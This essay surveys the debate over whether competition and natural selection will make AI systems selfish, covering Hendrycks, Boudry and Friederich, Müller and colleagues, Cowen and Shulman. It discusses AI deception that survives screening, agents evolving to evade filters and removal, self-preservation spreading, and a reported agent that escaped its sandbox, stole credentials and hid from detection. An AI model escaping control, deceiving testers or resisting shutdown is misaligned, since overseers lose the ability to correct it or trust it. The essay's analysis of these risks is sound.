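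This could happen even among well-meaning people. Suppose ten companies sell similar agents. Nine of them test each new version for two months, and the tenth tests for two weeks. If customers buy whatever is newest and most capable, the tenth company gets about six weeks of extra sales from every release and can spend the money on computing power for the next one. The other nine can test less or lose market share. Each manager decides freely, yet an outsider who knew only what customers wanted could predict how the market would change. Hendrycks therefore thinks natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development", although he allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

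Hendrycks takes his evidence from the history of AI, in which developers gave up some understanding at each step in return for better performance. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching 200 million moves a second under rules that engineers could read and explain. Twenty years later AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted. Hendrycks observes that researchers used to talk about designing AI systems and now talk about steering them.

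This history shows that developers will give up a safety property when it reduces performance. It is weaker evidence about competition, because a laboratory with no rivals would also have had good reason to abandon the older methods, which could not do most of what people wanted. It also provides little evidence about selfishness, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no harder to switch off.

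### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich object that the meaning of "natural selection" shifts partway through Hendrycks's argument. When he shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, the term covers any selection, including dog breeding. When he infers from lions and cuckoos that AI will become selfish, it covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the basic process is the same, but they think the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will result. For example, owners killed or refused to breed many dogs that attacked people, and this ruthless selection has made many breeds meek.

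Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as human control over an animal's reproduction, or "deciding who gets to mate with whom". House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are clearly domesticated. People decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. People also decide which systems to approve and release.

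The test does not measure safety, as Boudry and Friederich point out. If an army develops weapons by keeping whichever AI kills most effectively, that AI is fully domesticated, just as a fighting dog is. They claim only that domesticated systems will have the traits their breeders favour, and that most AI developers have reason to get rid of systems that deceive people or seek power.

They cite aviation and nuclear energy as evidence that competition need not spoil this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped to bankrupt the company. Some early critics of nuclear energy expected competition for cheap reactors to weaken safety standards, but the standards rose for decades.

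Both industries had strict regulators, and their engineers understood the machines. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate and to understand. A regulator can list the limited number of ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI has countless uses and possible misuses, and its developers understand it much less well than engineers understand a reactor. Another difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. An airline's customers share the risk of a crash, but a company that buys an AI agent to sell insurance by telephone is not the one the agent misleads, and may be quite happy with the results. The two precedents show that competition can produce safe technology when customers and the law reward safety, but not whether the market for AI rewards it.

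Boudry is optimistic. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. Newer models have scored better on alignment tests. But Boudry describes his co-author, Friederich, as much more worried about AI risk than he is.

A distinction in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* helps to separate the two positions. In "methodical" selection a breeder works towards a goal, while in "unconscious" selection people keep the animals they like best and the breed changes without anyone having planned it. A manager who renews whichever agent earned the most money last quarter is selecting unconsciously. People still control the agent's reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich say, but nobody has decided what agents in general should become. Hendrycks's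 argument depends only on the absence of that decision and a reason to think that the agents that earn most will also be the more dangerous ones.

### Many breeders or an ecology?

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions thrive. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their conclusion that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

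Boudry replies that husbandry has nearly always been decentralised. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and the older breeds of dog by making their own decisions, often without thinking about the long-term effects, and the results were still domesticated. He adds that a variety of selectors may even be safer than a single one. Dog breeders with different aims produced many kinds of dog, so people who want different things from AI are unlikely to push it all towards one selfish, domineering type.

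That is a good argument about the typical lineage, but Müller and colleagues have reason to worry about the worst one. Suppose each of *k* independent selectors has a small chance *p* of producing a dangerous lineage. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each of 500 selectors has a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous lineage, the chance that at least one does is 99.3 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real selectors influence one another, but variety among selectors can make a general drift towards selfishness less likely while making at least one dangerous lineage more likely. How much that lineage matters depends on whether it spreads and whether anyone can stop it. The authorities can seize a dangerous dog, but they would find it much harder to recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

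Independent breeders may also want the same thing. Dairy farmers in different countries bred cows that gave more milk without agreeing on a plan. Most people who use AI agents want them to finish long tasks with little supervision, and any side effects of that preference will appear in many lineages at once. The comparison with dogs is therefore reassuring only for traits on which people's preferences differ.

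Still, Boudry is right that selection does not become blind just because more people are doing the selecting. When a thousand hobbyists each choose a model, humans are making the choices. Blind selection would begin when a variant could spread without anyone choosing it. Publishing a model's weights does not by itself bring that about, but it does remove the developer's power to stop someone else from trying.

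### Engagement, evasion and attack

Even if every AI company selected for docility, other people would still select among the systems after release. Müller and colleagues describe this as selection at several stages of an algorithm's "life history". A social media platform may keep the versions that hold people's attention, a spammer those that get past filters, and a hostile government those best at breaking into computers. This could bring back "selfish" traits that developers had removed.

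Boudry accepts that this may happen but denies that it is blind evolution. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive to make money, and it would be odd to blame the cigarettes' own evolutionary interests. Criminals who breed AI for crime are likewise still breeders, and he thinks the word "selfish" obscures their role. He and Friederich had already argued that it is simpler to say people like cocker spaniels' floppy ears than to say the dogs' genes produce those ears to manipulate people into copying the genes.

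Müller and colleagues find the reversed description more useful. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Similarly, bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that what gets copied in AI is a trait or pattern of weights that makes developers more likely to choose a model.

The spaniel example works because the breeder can see the ears and wants them. A company that keeps whichever chatbot people talk to longest may not know why they keep talking. The chatbot could be giving good advice, flattering them, or making lonely people feel guilty about logging off. Similarly, Hendrycks argues that when people train an AI by rewarding answers they believe are true, they also reward it for telling them what they already believe. In such cases people set the criterion but don't choose the traits that meet it, so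 asking what helps a variant spread can reveal more than asking what the company wanted.

An AI agent's ability to evade filters directly affects how well people can control it. Suppose a spammer's program produces a thousand variants of an agent every day and keeps the ones that a security company fails to block. The spammer wants sales and doesn't need to understand how any of the variants get through. Boudry can fairly call this domestication, since a person runs the program and can turn it off. But the agents are becoming harder for everyone else to control, and they would already be good at evading filters if they ever escaped from the spammer.

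### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues argue that AI differs from livestock in the trait that people most want to improve. Breeders changed animals' fur colour and the taste of their milk, neither of which affects how easily people can control them. Developers are trying to increase AI's cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what allows people to control other animals. A figure caption accompanying the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper describes the two cases as selection on traits "unlinked or linked to controllability".

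This account of domestication leaves out dogs, the most relevant example. People have selected dogs for tameness, which makes them easier to control, and herding dogs are both clever and obedient. AI developers can likewise select for ability and obedience together, and they already train models to follow instructions. Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply that usefulness and controllability conflict. An agent that asks for permission before every step is easy to control, but few people would pay for it. Dogs are also far less intelligent than their owners, so their example doesn't show whether AI systems would stay obedient if they became as intelligent as people.

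Boudry says programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for greater ability. The computers now play much better than any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control than they were. He concludes that a desire for dominance or self-preservation does not "just come along for the ride" as ability increases, and that it arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

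The chess example refutes the idea that greater ability always means less control. How far it extends to general agents depends on how their possible actions compare with a chess program's. A chess program can only make legal moves, and none of them can affect the programmer, the power supply or the person recording the score. It wins or loses according to the position on the board. A stronger program finds better moves but gains no new kind of action, so selection for chess ability cannot reward interference with people, however long it continues.

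An agent that can write software and use the internet is in a different position, because its task takes place in the same world as its supervisors. If it is told to get a high score on a test, it can solve the problems or look for a way into the computer that marks them. Greater ability helps with both. Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction. They say a chess program lacks "situational awareness" because it has narrow, short-sighted goals and no knowledge of what it is or how people trained it. They also report that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness, because those systems will be more powerful.

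A reader of Boudry's later essay challenged him with an actual case, in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader said the system stole credentials and set up many short-lived environments to avoid detection. The reader argued that this was in effect self-preservation and replication, and that it required no malice, only great skill at pursuing a given path.

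Boudry can still say that this is no evidence of an evolved drive to survive, because a system can also avoid detection in order to finish a task. But the incident is a strong reason not to use chess to predict what general agents will do. If the reader's account is right, the system did not need a desire for dominance to get out of control, only a task, enough skill, and a way to succeed that its supervisors had not blocked.

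Müller and colleagues say that selection for intelligence makes AI systems more able to escape control, and Boudry answers that it does not make them want to. Both could be true, in which case the motive would have to come from something other than that selection. The obvious candidate is Hinton's subgoal argument, that a system would seek control because control helps with its task. Boudry finds that argument weak and speculative, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a version of his essay, says that it rests on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". His confidence in the chess example depends as much on his judgement of Hinton's argument as on evolutionary biology.

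### Judging systems from the outside

Breeders can only select for traits they can detect. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", a genetics term for an organism's outward traits as opposed to its genes. Testers will see what a system does but not why, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Some arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. If a system fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably plausible:

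*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handled a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, which would be false if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but he points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing that genes existed. As an example of the risk, he and Friederich note that potato growers often produced poisonous varieties by accident when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Agriculture survived, and nobody would say that the potatoes had evolved by blind selection.

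The potato grower had some advantages over an AI tester. A new potato variety spreads only as fast as farmers plant it, so people can discover that it's poisonous before most farmers have adopted it, while a company can give millions of customers a new AI model in a day. A potato is also just as poisonous during a test as at any other time, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it's being tested.

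Even so, a hidden trait needs some advantage to spread. If two kinds of AI system do equally well on every test, developers will copy both at the same rate, even if one would misbehave when nobody was watching. Selection then leaves their shares of the population unchanged. The badly behaved kind becomes more common only if its misbehaviour brings some advantage after release, such as higher profits from a fraud that nobody notices. Testing only outward behaviour therefore weakens developers' control over which traits spread, but does not by itself select for selfishness.

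### Does today's deception count as evolved?

Müller and colleagues wrote in April that AI models already show "deceptive competence" and can keep hidden triggers despite ordinary safety measures. These triggers are cues that switch a model from normal to harmful behaviour. If so, the people selecting AI systems can no longer tell which ones are safe. Boudry objects that Müller and colleagues gave no reference for their claim, and he doubts that deception is the right word.

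In biology, Boudry explains, a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but moths with better markings leave more descendants. Boudry sees no such process behind a language model's false statements. The model has learned from the writing of people who lie, so it produces lies where they fit the context. Séb Krier, an AI researcher at Google, says that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, and in a romance it will declare undying love.

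Boudry and Friederich had considered a harder case in their original paper, in which an AI knows which traits its developers are selecting for and pretends to have them. They argue that an AI with a reason to pretend must already have selfish aims, so the pretence cannot explain how it became selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers ever responding effectively. They know of no convincing reason to expect that, though they accept that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

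In their July reply, Müller and colleagues largely drop the question of where AI deception came from. They now say that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. An AI could use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, and uncontrolled evolution could start from there. This argument is better than the April one, because a false report misleads a tester just as badly if the model learned to write it from novels. In making it, they also concede Boudry's point that existing deception is no evidence of Darwinian selection among AI systems.

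Boudry believes that selection currently works against deception, since laboratories retrain models that they catch deceiving people. That is plausible for deception they can detect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants, of which 900 are honest, 80 deceive clumsily and 20 deceive subtly. A screening test removes 95 per cent of the clumsy deceivers, 10 per cent of the subtle ones and none of the honest variants. This would leave 900 honest variants, 4 clumsy deceivers and 18 subtle ones.

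| Variants | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 900 |
| Clumsily deceptive | 80 | 4 |
| Subtly deceptive | 20 | 18 |
| Deceptive share of all variants | 10% | 2.4% |
| Subtle share of deceptive variants | 20% | 82% |

Domestication has worked as Boudry says it does and made deception much rarer, but most of the deception that remains is the kind the test cannot detect. A developer who looked only at the falling number of detected cases would see the improvement but miss the shift towards deception that is harder to find. How worrying this is depends on whether subtle deceivers exist in the first place, and on whether researchers learn to look inside models instead of relying on their behaviour.

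### Who selects, and how near is a loss of control?

Boudry and Müller's group agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think that uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AI would be dangerous and want to keep self-replicating agents from spreading in the wild. Müller and colleagues do not claim that today's leading models evolve in the wild. According to The Brighter Side of News, they say in their April paper that work on open-ended self-improvement remains largely in sandboxes (closed test environments), and that breeding is less likely than uncontrolled evolution to end in catastrophe. The two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is, and in his commentary Boudry called the group's assessment of this "overstated".

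Müller and colleagues see programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and keeps the useful changes, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions have offspring. The July reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. It states that evolution did not produce these abilities, but presents them as evidence that a transition to uncontrolled selection is now technically possible.

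In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has been under human control for its whole history. Müller and colleagues said they had meant that the routes by which such diseases reach people were known in advance and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

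His appeal to long periods of wild evolution is less comforting for AI than for viruses. As Hendrycks points out, evolution depends on the number of generations, and AI generations can be short. Ten thousand generations take 5,000 years if each requires training a large model for six months, but only about fourteen months if an agent rewrites its instructions and starts a successor every hour. So if blind selection begins, it will probably change instructions, code and stored memories much faster than the underlying models.

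Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem will be of little use to regulators unless someone can measure it. They propose checking an AI system and the software around it for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to successors.
- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging.
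- Something selects among the variants.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

A coding agent that keeps notes, edits its own tools and works online under a company's supervision may already meet all of these conditions except the first. The list is a better guide to whether a system could evolve than to who would do the selecting. Rana and Singh count benchmarks and market performance as selection pressures alongside survival and evasion, so a completely domesticated system can meet the fourth condition. Independent copying is the condition that would stop people from deciding which systems spread, especially if the agent could also find its own computing power.

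Hendrycks has less in common with Boudry and Friederich, because his argument does not require AI systems to escape. People could approve every copy and still have no practical way to choose differently from their rivals. Evidence that companies can give up speed or profit for safety without losing their place in the market would count against his argument, but evidence that developers remain in charge of releases would not. The history of aviation suggests that whether companies can make this trade-off depends heavily on regulation.

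Besides human breeders and blind selection, AI systems themselves could shape the traits of their successors. Hendrycks expects people to lose influence over the next generation of AI if AI systems run the projects that develop it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an advanced AI would plan its successors intelligently, so the process would not be blind and there would be no particular reason to expect evolved selfishness. They may be right about selfishness, but the AI might still not choose the traits that people would have chosen.

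## What traits would competition favour?

Hendrycks expects competition to produce much the same kind of AI whether a company rents out chatbots or programs copy themselves across an open network, even though these settings reward different behaviour. He argues that the systems that spread most will take over work that people do now, deceive people when doing so is useful, gain power and accept few moral constraints.

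Hendrycks sums up these traits as selfishness, in the evolutionary sense. His lecture slides count nepotism as well as egoism as selfish, so an AI that gave up its own existence to help its copies would still qualify. An AI that took over a clerk's job and left the clerk unemployed would often qualify too, even if it had no awareness of the clerk. By that standard, power looms were also selfish, because they put weavers out of work. The definition is consistent, but it covers everything from job losses to human extinction, so evidence that AIs will displace workers is not evidence that they will cause extinction.

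### How selfish traits might spread

The claim about jobs is the easiest to accept. If an AI does a task more cheaply than a person, a firm that uses it can undercut one that doesn't. Hendrycks adds that computer chips work at least a million times faster than nerve cells. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of eleven days to think for each second of a negotiation. These advantages don't require deception or a wish for power, but they put AI systems in positions where those traits would do more damage.

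Whether weak moral constraints spread, as in Hendrycks's story of the agent told not to get caught, depends on the penalties. Suppose a fraud brings in £10,000, a firm loses £1 million if inspectors detect it, and the chance of detection is *d*. The average gain is

(1 − *d*) × £10,000 − *d* × £1,000,000

This is zero when *d* is about 1 per cent, so the honest agent does better wherever inspectors catch more than about one fraud in a hundred. If inspectors catch 2 per cent of frauds, a firm that commits one a year loses £10,200 a year on average, but in any given year 98 out of 100 such firms come out £10,000 ahead of their honest rivals. Managers who copy whatever worked for other firms last year will therefore mostly be copying undetected fraud.

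Self-preservation could spread among AIs even if they have no drive to survive. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a business's daily operations. The business will probably keep the second for longer, even if it is no better. Old software already persists this way. Some banks still run programs written decades ago because replacing them is risky. An AI could also help itself stay in use by arguing that an off switch makes it less reliable.

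Power is less certain to help an agent spread. An agent with more influence can do more for its owner, which gives owners a reason to choose it. But Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that hoarding power can reduce fitness, and that an agent may do better by using its resources to create offspring. He mentions that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. Similarly, a modest translation program that comes with every phone may have far more copies than a system that runs a national power grid.

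Deception is harder to select against because a capable agent may be able to tell when people are watching. Volkswagen wrote software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that aggression and cheating have survived thousands of generations of punishment because people with those inclinations mostly hold back when they would be caught, and then pass the inclinations on to their children. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty with AI. Unlike societies policing people, developers can examine an AI's internal workings and put the same system through a thousand staged temptations, though both methods are imperfect.

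Even a perfect lie detector would not catch an AI that believed its own false claims. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly. Hendrycks mentions a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI could likewise sincerely report that a dangerous plan was safe.

### Would the sources of altruism protect people?

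Natural selection also produced vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and sterile ants that spend their lives tending the queen and her larvae. Hendrycks therefore needs to explain why AI systems would not evolve similar kindness towards people. He goes through most of the mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation that the biologist Martin Nowak identified. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* summarises these as direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and network reciprocity.

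Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. In a standard model, each act of help costs an agent *c*, the favour it gets back is worth *b*, and after each exchange the two parties meet again with probability *w*. If either stops helping, so does the other. Cooperation then pays if

*w* > *c* / *b*

If an AI gives up 1 unit to help a person and the person's help is worth 3, cooperation benefits the AI when the chance of meeting again is above one in three. If the person's help is worth only 1.05, the chance has to be above 95 per cent. If it is worth less than 1, cooperation never benefits the AI. Hendrycks expects the value of human help to fall in this way as AI becomes more capable, and points out that people seldom cooperate with ravens.

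In his slides, he extends the argument to trade. Economists would object that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can design ten machine parts in an hour or assemble five, while a person can design one or assemble two. The AI gives up two designs for each part it assembles, but the person gives up only half a design. Both gain if the AI trades one design for each part the person assembles.

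However, this shows only that trading beats working alone. If the AI could take the land and electricity that support the person and use them to run another copy of itself, it would get five assembled parts an hour without paying anyone. Trade protects people as long as something, such as a working legal system or human control of the power supply, makes taking these resources a worse option for the AI than buying what it needs.

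Indirect reciprocity, which depends on reputation, might hold up better than Hendrycks allows. A company looking for an AI supplier can avoid one whose systems have cheated other customers, even if those customers were too weak to retaliate. AI systems might also judge one another by how they treat people. But they might come to see people as too different from themselves for this to affect their trust in one another, just as most people do not distrust a neighbour for eating beef.

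Kin selection favours help to relatives because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Hendrycks observes that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, yet this has brought cows little benefit. Among AI systems, kin selection would favour nepotism towards one another.

Group selection can favour self-sacrifice if groups with many self-sacrificing members outcompete other groups. Hendrycks thinks groups of AI systems would do better without people once people had nothing to add. He also notes that chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and treat other troops viciously. At present, the competing groups are mostly companies and countries, which contain both people and AI systems. Competition between companies may well favour AI that deals honestly with its own company's staff, but it offers less protection to customers and none to people in a rival country.

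In network reciprocity, which Hendrycks does not discuss, cooperators do well by clustering together. People who dealt only with honest AI systems could keep the benefits of cooperation among themselves, as long as they could recognise and exclude dishonest ones.

Hendrycks argues that the hope that more intelligent AI will be more moral depends on three claims: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for human beings, and AI systems will act on them. If each claim had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about a third. An AI that sincerely wanted to maximise happiness might conclude that digital minds would produce more of it than people from the same space and energy.

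Hendrycks makes a good case that evolution would not protect people if they didn't intervene. He has more trouble ruling out that people could protect themselves by deliberately selecting for gentleness, as they did when breeding dogs.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar complaint about missing human choices. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he says he cannot see why Hendrycks finds the argument so convincing, and reports that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen asks why Hendrycks has not built a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He also thinks some of the evidence is poor. One example is a story about people in colonial Delhi breeding cobras to collect a bounty, which he believes is probably false.

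Cowen suggests two assumptions for such a model, one of which is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, just as users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubts this would favour ruthlessness, since he would not want to hire a ruthless research assistant himself.

The assumption does not settle whether the winners would be good for people. A chatbot that users slightly prefer will gradually take over the market, equally fast whether they prefer it for its honesty or its flattery. Cowen is right that the model needs to include human preferences. The result then depends on what people like and how well they can judge it, neither of which follows from evolutionary theory.

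Cowen also suggests including principal-agent contracts, in which someone who delegates a task (the principal) ties the agent's pay to results because the principal can't watch everything the agent does. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff, the principal can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep whatever it produces beyond that. Any loss from shirking then falls entirely on the agent, so it has no reason to shirk. A risk-averse agent dislikes the gamble, so the principal has to take on some of the risk, and the agent works less hard than it should. Cowen expects it would still do a fair amount of work. If it did none, people might stop investing in such AIs, and selection would remove them.

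Such a contract must offer something the AI wants. Computing power is an obvious reward, but offering it would give the most copies to the systems that most wanted computing power, which is the trait that worries Hendrycks. In addition, the contract can depend only on results that the principal sees, so it rewards well-hidden fraud as much as honest work. These problems show that a model with Cowen's assumptions could support either side, depending on what people can observe, though they don't show that contracts would fail.

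### What buyers reward and what escape would reward

Boudry argues in Human Progress that current pressures mostly favour friendly, cooperative AI. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges someone to leave their spouse, its maker hurries to eliminate the behaviour. Some models have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a system that did not do what people wanted "would be severely unfit and soon die out". They say regulation and liability laws can add to this pressure.

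AI developers start with one advantage over dog breeders. Boudry points out that dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter because thousands of years of domestication have not fully erased the instincts of their wild ancestors. He wants AI systems without even a hint of self-preservation, and these systems have no wild ancestors to inherit it from. But they learn from the writing of people who want to stay alive, so developers may still have some self-preservation to remove.

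If AI systems spread without human approval, different traits would pay. The table compares the two kinds of selection.

| Trait | Effect when people select | Effect under uncontrolled selection |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to people | Helps greatly | Helps only if it brings in computing power |
| Agreeableness | Helps, and so does flattery | Helps if it discourages people from removing the system |
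| Looking good to evaluators | Helps, even if the impression is false | Makes little difference once nobody evaluates |
| Accepting shutdown | Helps if buyers or regulators insist on it | Harms badly |
| Copying quickly | Makes little difference, since people decide how many copies to run | Helps greatly |
| Taking computing power | Harms if people notice | Helps greatly |
| Evading removal | Harms if people notice | Helps greatly |

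Evading removal deserves special attention because attempts to remove a population also select for the individuals best at surviving them, as antibiotics do. Quillette notes that centuries of effort have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. (The claim is true of human diseases; vets have also eradicated rinderpest, a disease of cattle.)

Uncontrolled selection might not favour intelligence. If a machine can run either one copy of a large system or eight copies of a small one, each copy of the large system has to be at least eight times better at finding new machines to keep up. Viruses, for example, reproduce successfully with only a handful of genes. The problem doesn't arise for Hinton's two chatbots because extra computing power makes them smarter, but that may not be true of a program hiding on borrowed machines.

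Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of uncontrolled selection would produce systems that sought dominance and aggressively resisted being switched off. They therefore disagree about the middle column of the table, particularly about how often people would notice. Some abilities, such as persistence and skill at getting round obstacles, would help under both kinds of selection.

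### Would copies of one model compete with each other?

The argument so far applies whether the competitors are individual copies or whole lineages. The distinction matters for people, though, because a million copies that compete with each other for computing power pose a different problem from a million that act together.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, give the condition as *rb* − *c* > 0, or equivalently

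*rb* > *c*

*Evolution of Cooperation* gives the condition for selection to favour helping as *r* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same heritable trait. It is 1 for identical twins and 0.5 for full siblings. Hendrycks's paper reverses this inequality, but his conclusion about people and AI systems still holds because their relatedness is close to zero.

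Suppose a copy of an AI model gives up 1 unit of computing power so that its relatives gain a total of 1.2 units, and each unit produces the same number of successors. If relatedness is 1, the benefit counts as 1.2 units, which is more than the copy gave up, so selection favours the sacrifice. If relatedness is 0.5, the benefit counts as only 0.6 units, so selection favours keeping the computing power. Selection favours the sacrifice only when relatedness is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

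Experiments with robots support the rule. Waibel and colleagues evolved simulated groups of foraging robots and found that their altruism depended on relatedness, cost and benefit. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a version where robots could push small tokens to a nest alone or work together on larger ones. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which was best for each individually, while related robots evolved to cooperate on the large ones, to their own disadvantage. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports an even closer parallel to AI copies. A population of 100 robots evolved for 500 generations, each paired with either its own clone or a random partner. Across ten runs of each kind, clones evolved to help each other often. Robots with random partners helped less often than expected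 by chance, which means they actively avoided helping.

Relatedness between copies of a model depends on whether they share the trait that makes them help. Two new copies have identical weights, but an agent may store that trait in its notes or instructions, so copies can still differ in it. Suppose ten relatives share the gain of 1.2 equally, and nobody outside the lineage has the trait. If nine of the ten still have it, relatedness is about 0.9 and the benefit weighted by relatedness is 1.08. This exceeds the 1 unit the helper gives up, so selection still favours helping. If two have lost the trait, the weighted benefit falls to 0.96 and selection no longer favours helping. A fairly small amount of divergence can therefore end cooperation when the gains are modest. If the relatives gained 3 units instead of 1.2, selection would favour helping until about two-thirds of them had lost the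 trait.

The help must also benefit the lineage as a whole. If the relatives use their extra computing power to displace other copies of the same model, the helper has given up 1 unit just to redistribute resources within the lineage.

Hendrycks suggests that an AI might prefer to make slightly different offspring rather than exact copies of itself, because a rival that discovered one weakness could defeat every clone. This variation would make the lineage harder to wipe out but also harder to coordinate.

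Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours over many generations. It does not predict how two copies of a present-day chatbot will behave when they meet, which depends on their training and instructions. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to bargain over a house, the copies should compete, because their employers want them to. A company that owned all the copies would want to turn 1 unit of computing power into 1.2, however closely related the copies were.

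### Superorganisms and clans

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers how far copies of an emulation could cooperate. An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do the original person's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

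Shulman expects superorganisms to have a large economic advantage. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's task, then delete it and start a fresh one. No copy would be tired or bored, and Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. The employer could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, use the best as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would want to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion, perhaps because they regarded another copy's survival as their own.

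Competition could make this arrangement dominant. Since emulations are cheap to copy, their numbers would grow until wages barely covered the rent on their hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insisted on surviving would be unable to afford the hardware they run on. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it.

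Regular deletion would also prevent divergence, because copies that never lived long enough to change their values would stay almost perfectly related. Shulman thinks one superorganism could therefore staff a whole army or police force with reliable officers, who might protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. It could also fight wars that individuals would refuse to fight. If retaliation for a first strike killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population, that would be a disaster for people who valued their lives, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. Shulman's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), a talk he gave in Oxford, extends the argument to intelligent programs in general and compares the result to social insects.

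Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expects emulated minds to multiply but doubts that they would form such large units. He calls them "ems" in his book *The Age of Em*. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (Computational Complexity, 2016) defines a clan as all the ems descended from one human. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people, so a typical clan would be enormous.

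In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that sharing values is hard and brings less benefit than Shulman thinks. Families and firms maintain much more loyalty than nations do, which suggests that sharing values gets harder as groups grow. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. Deleting copies after a short time keeps their values the same but loses their experience. Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware, without being devoted to a superorganism.

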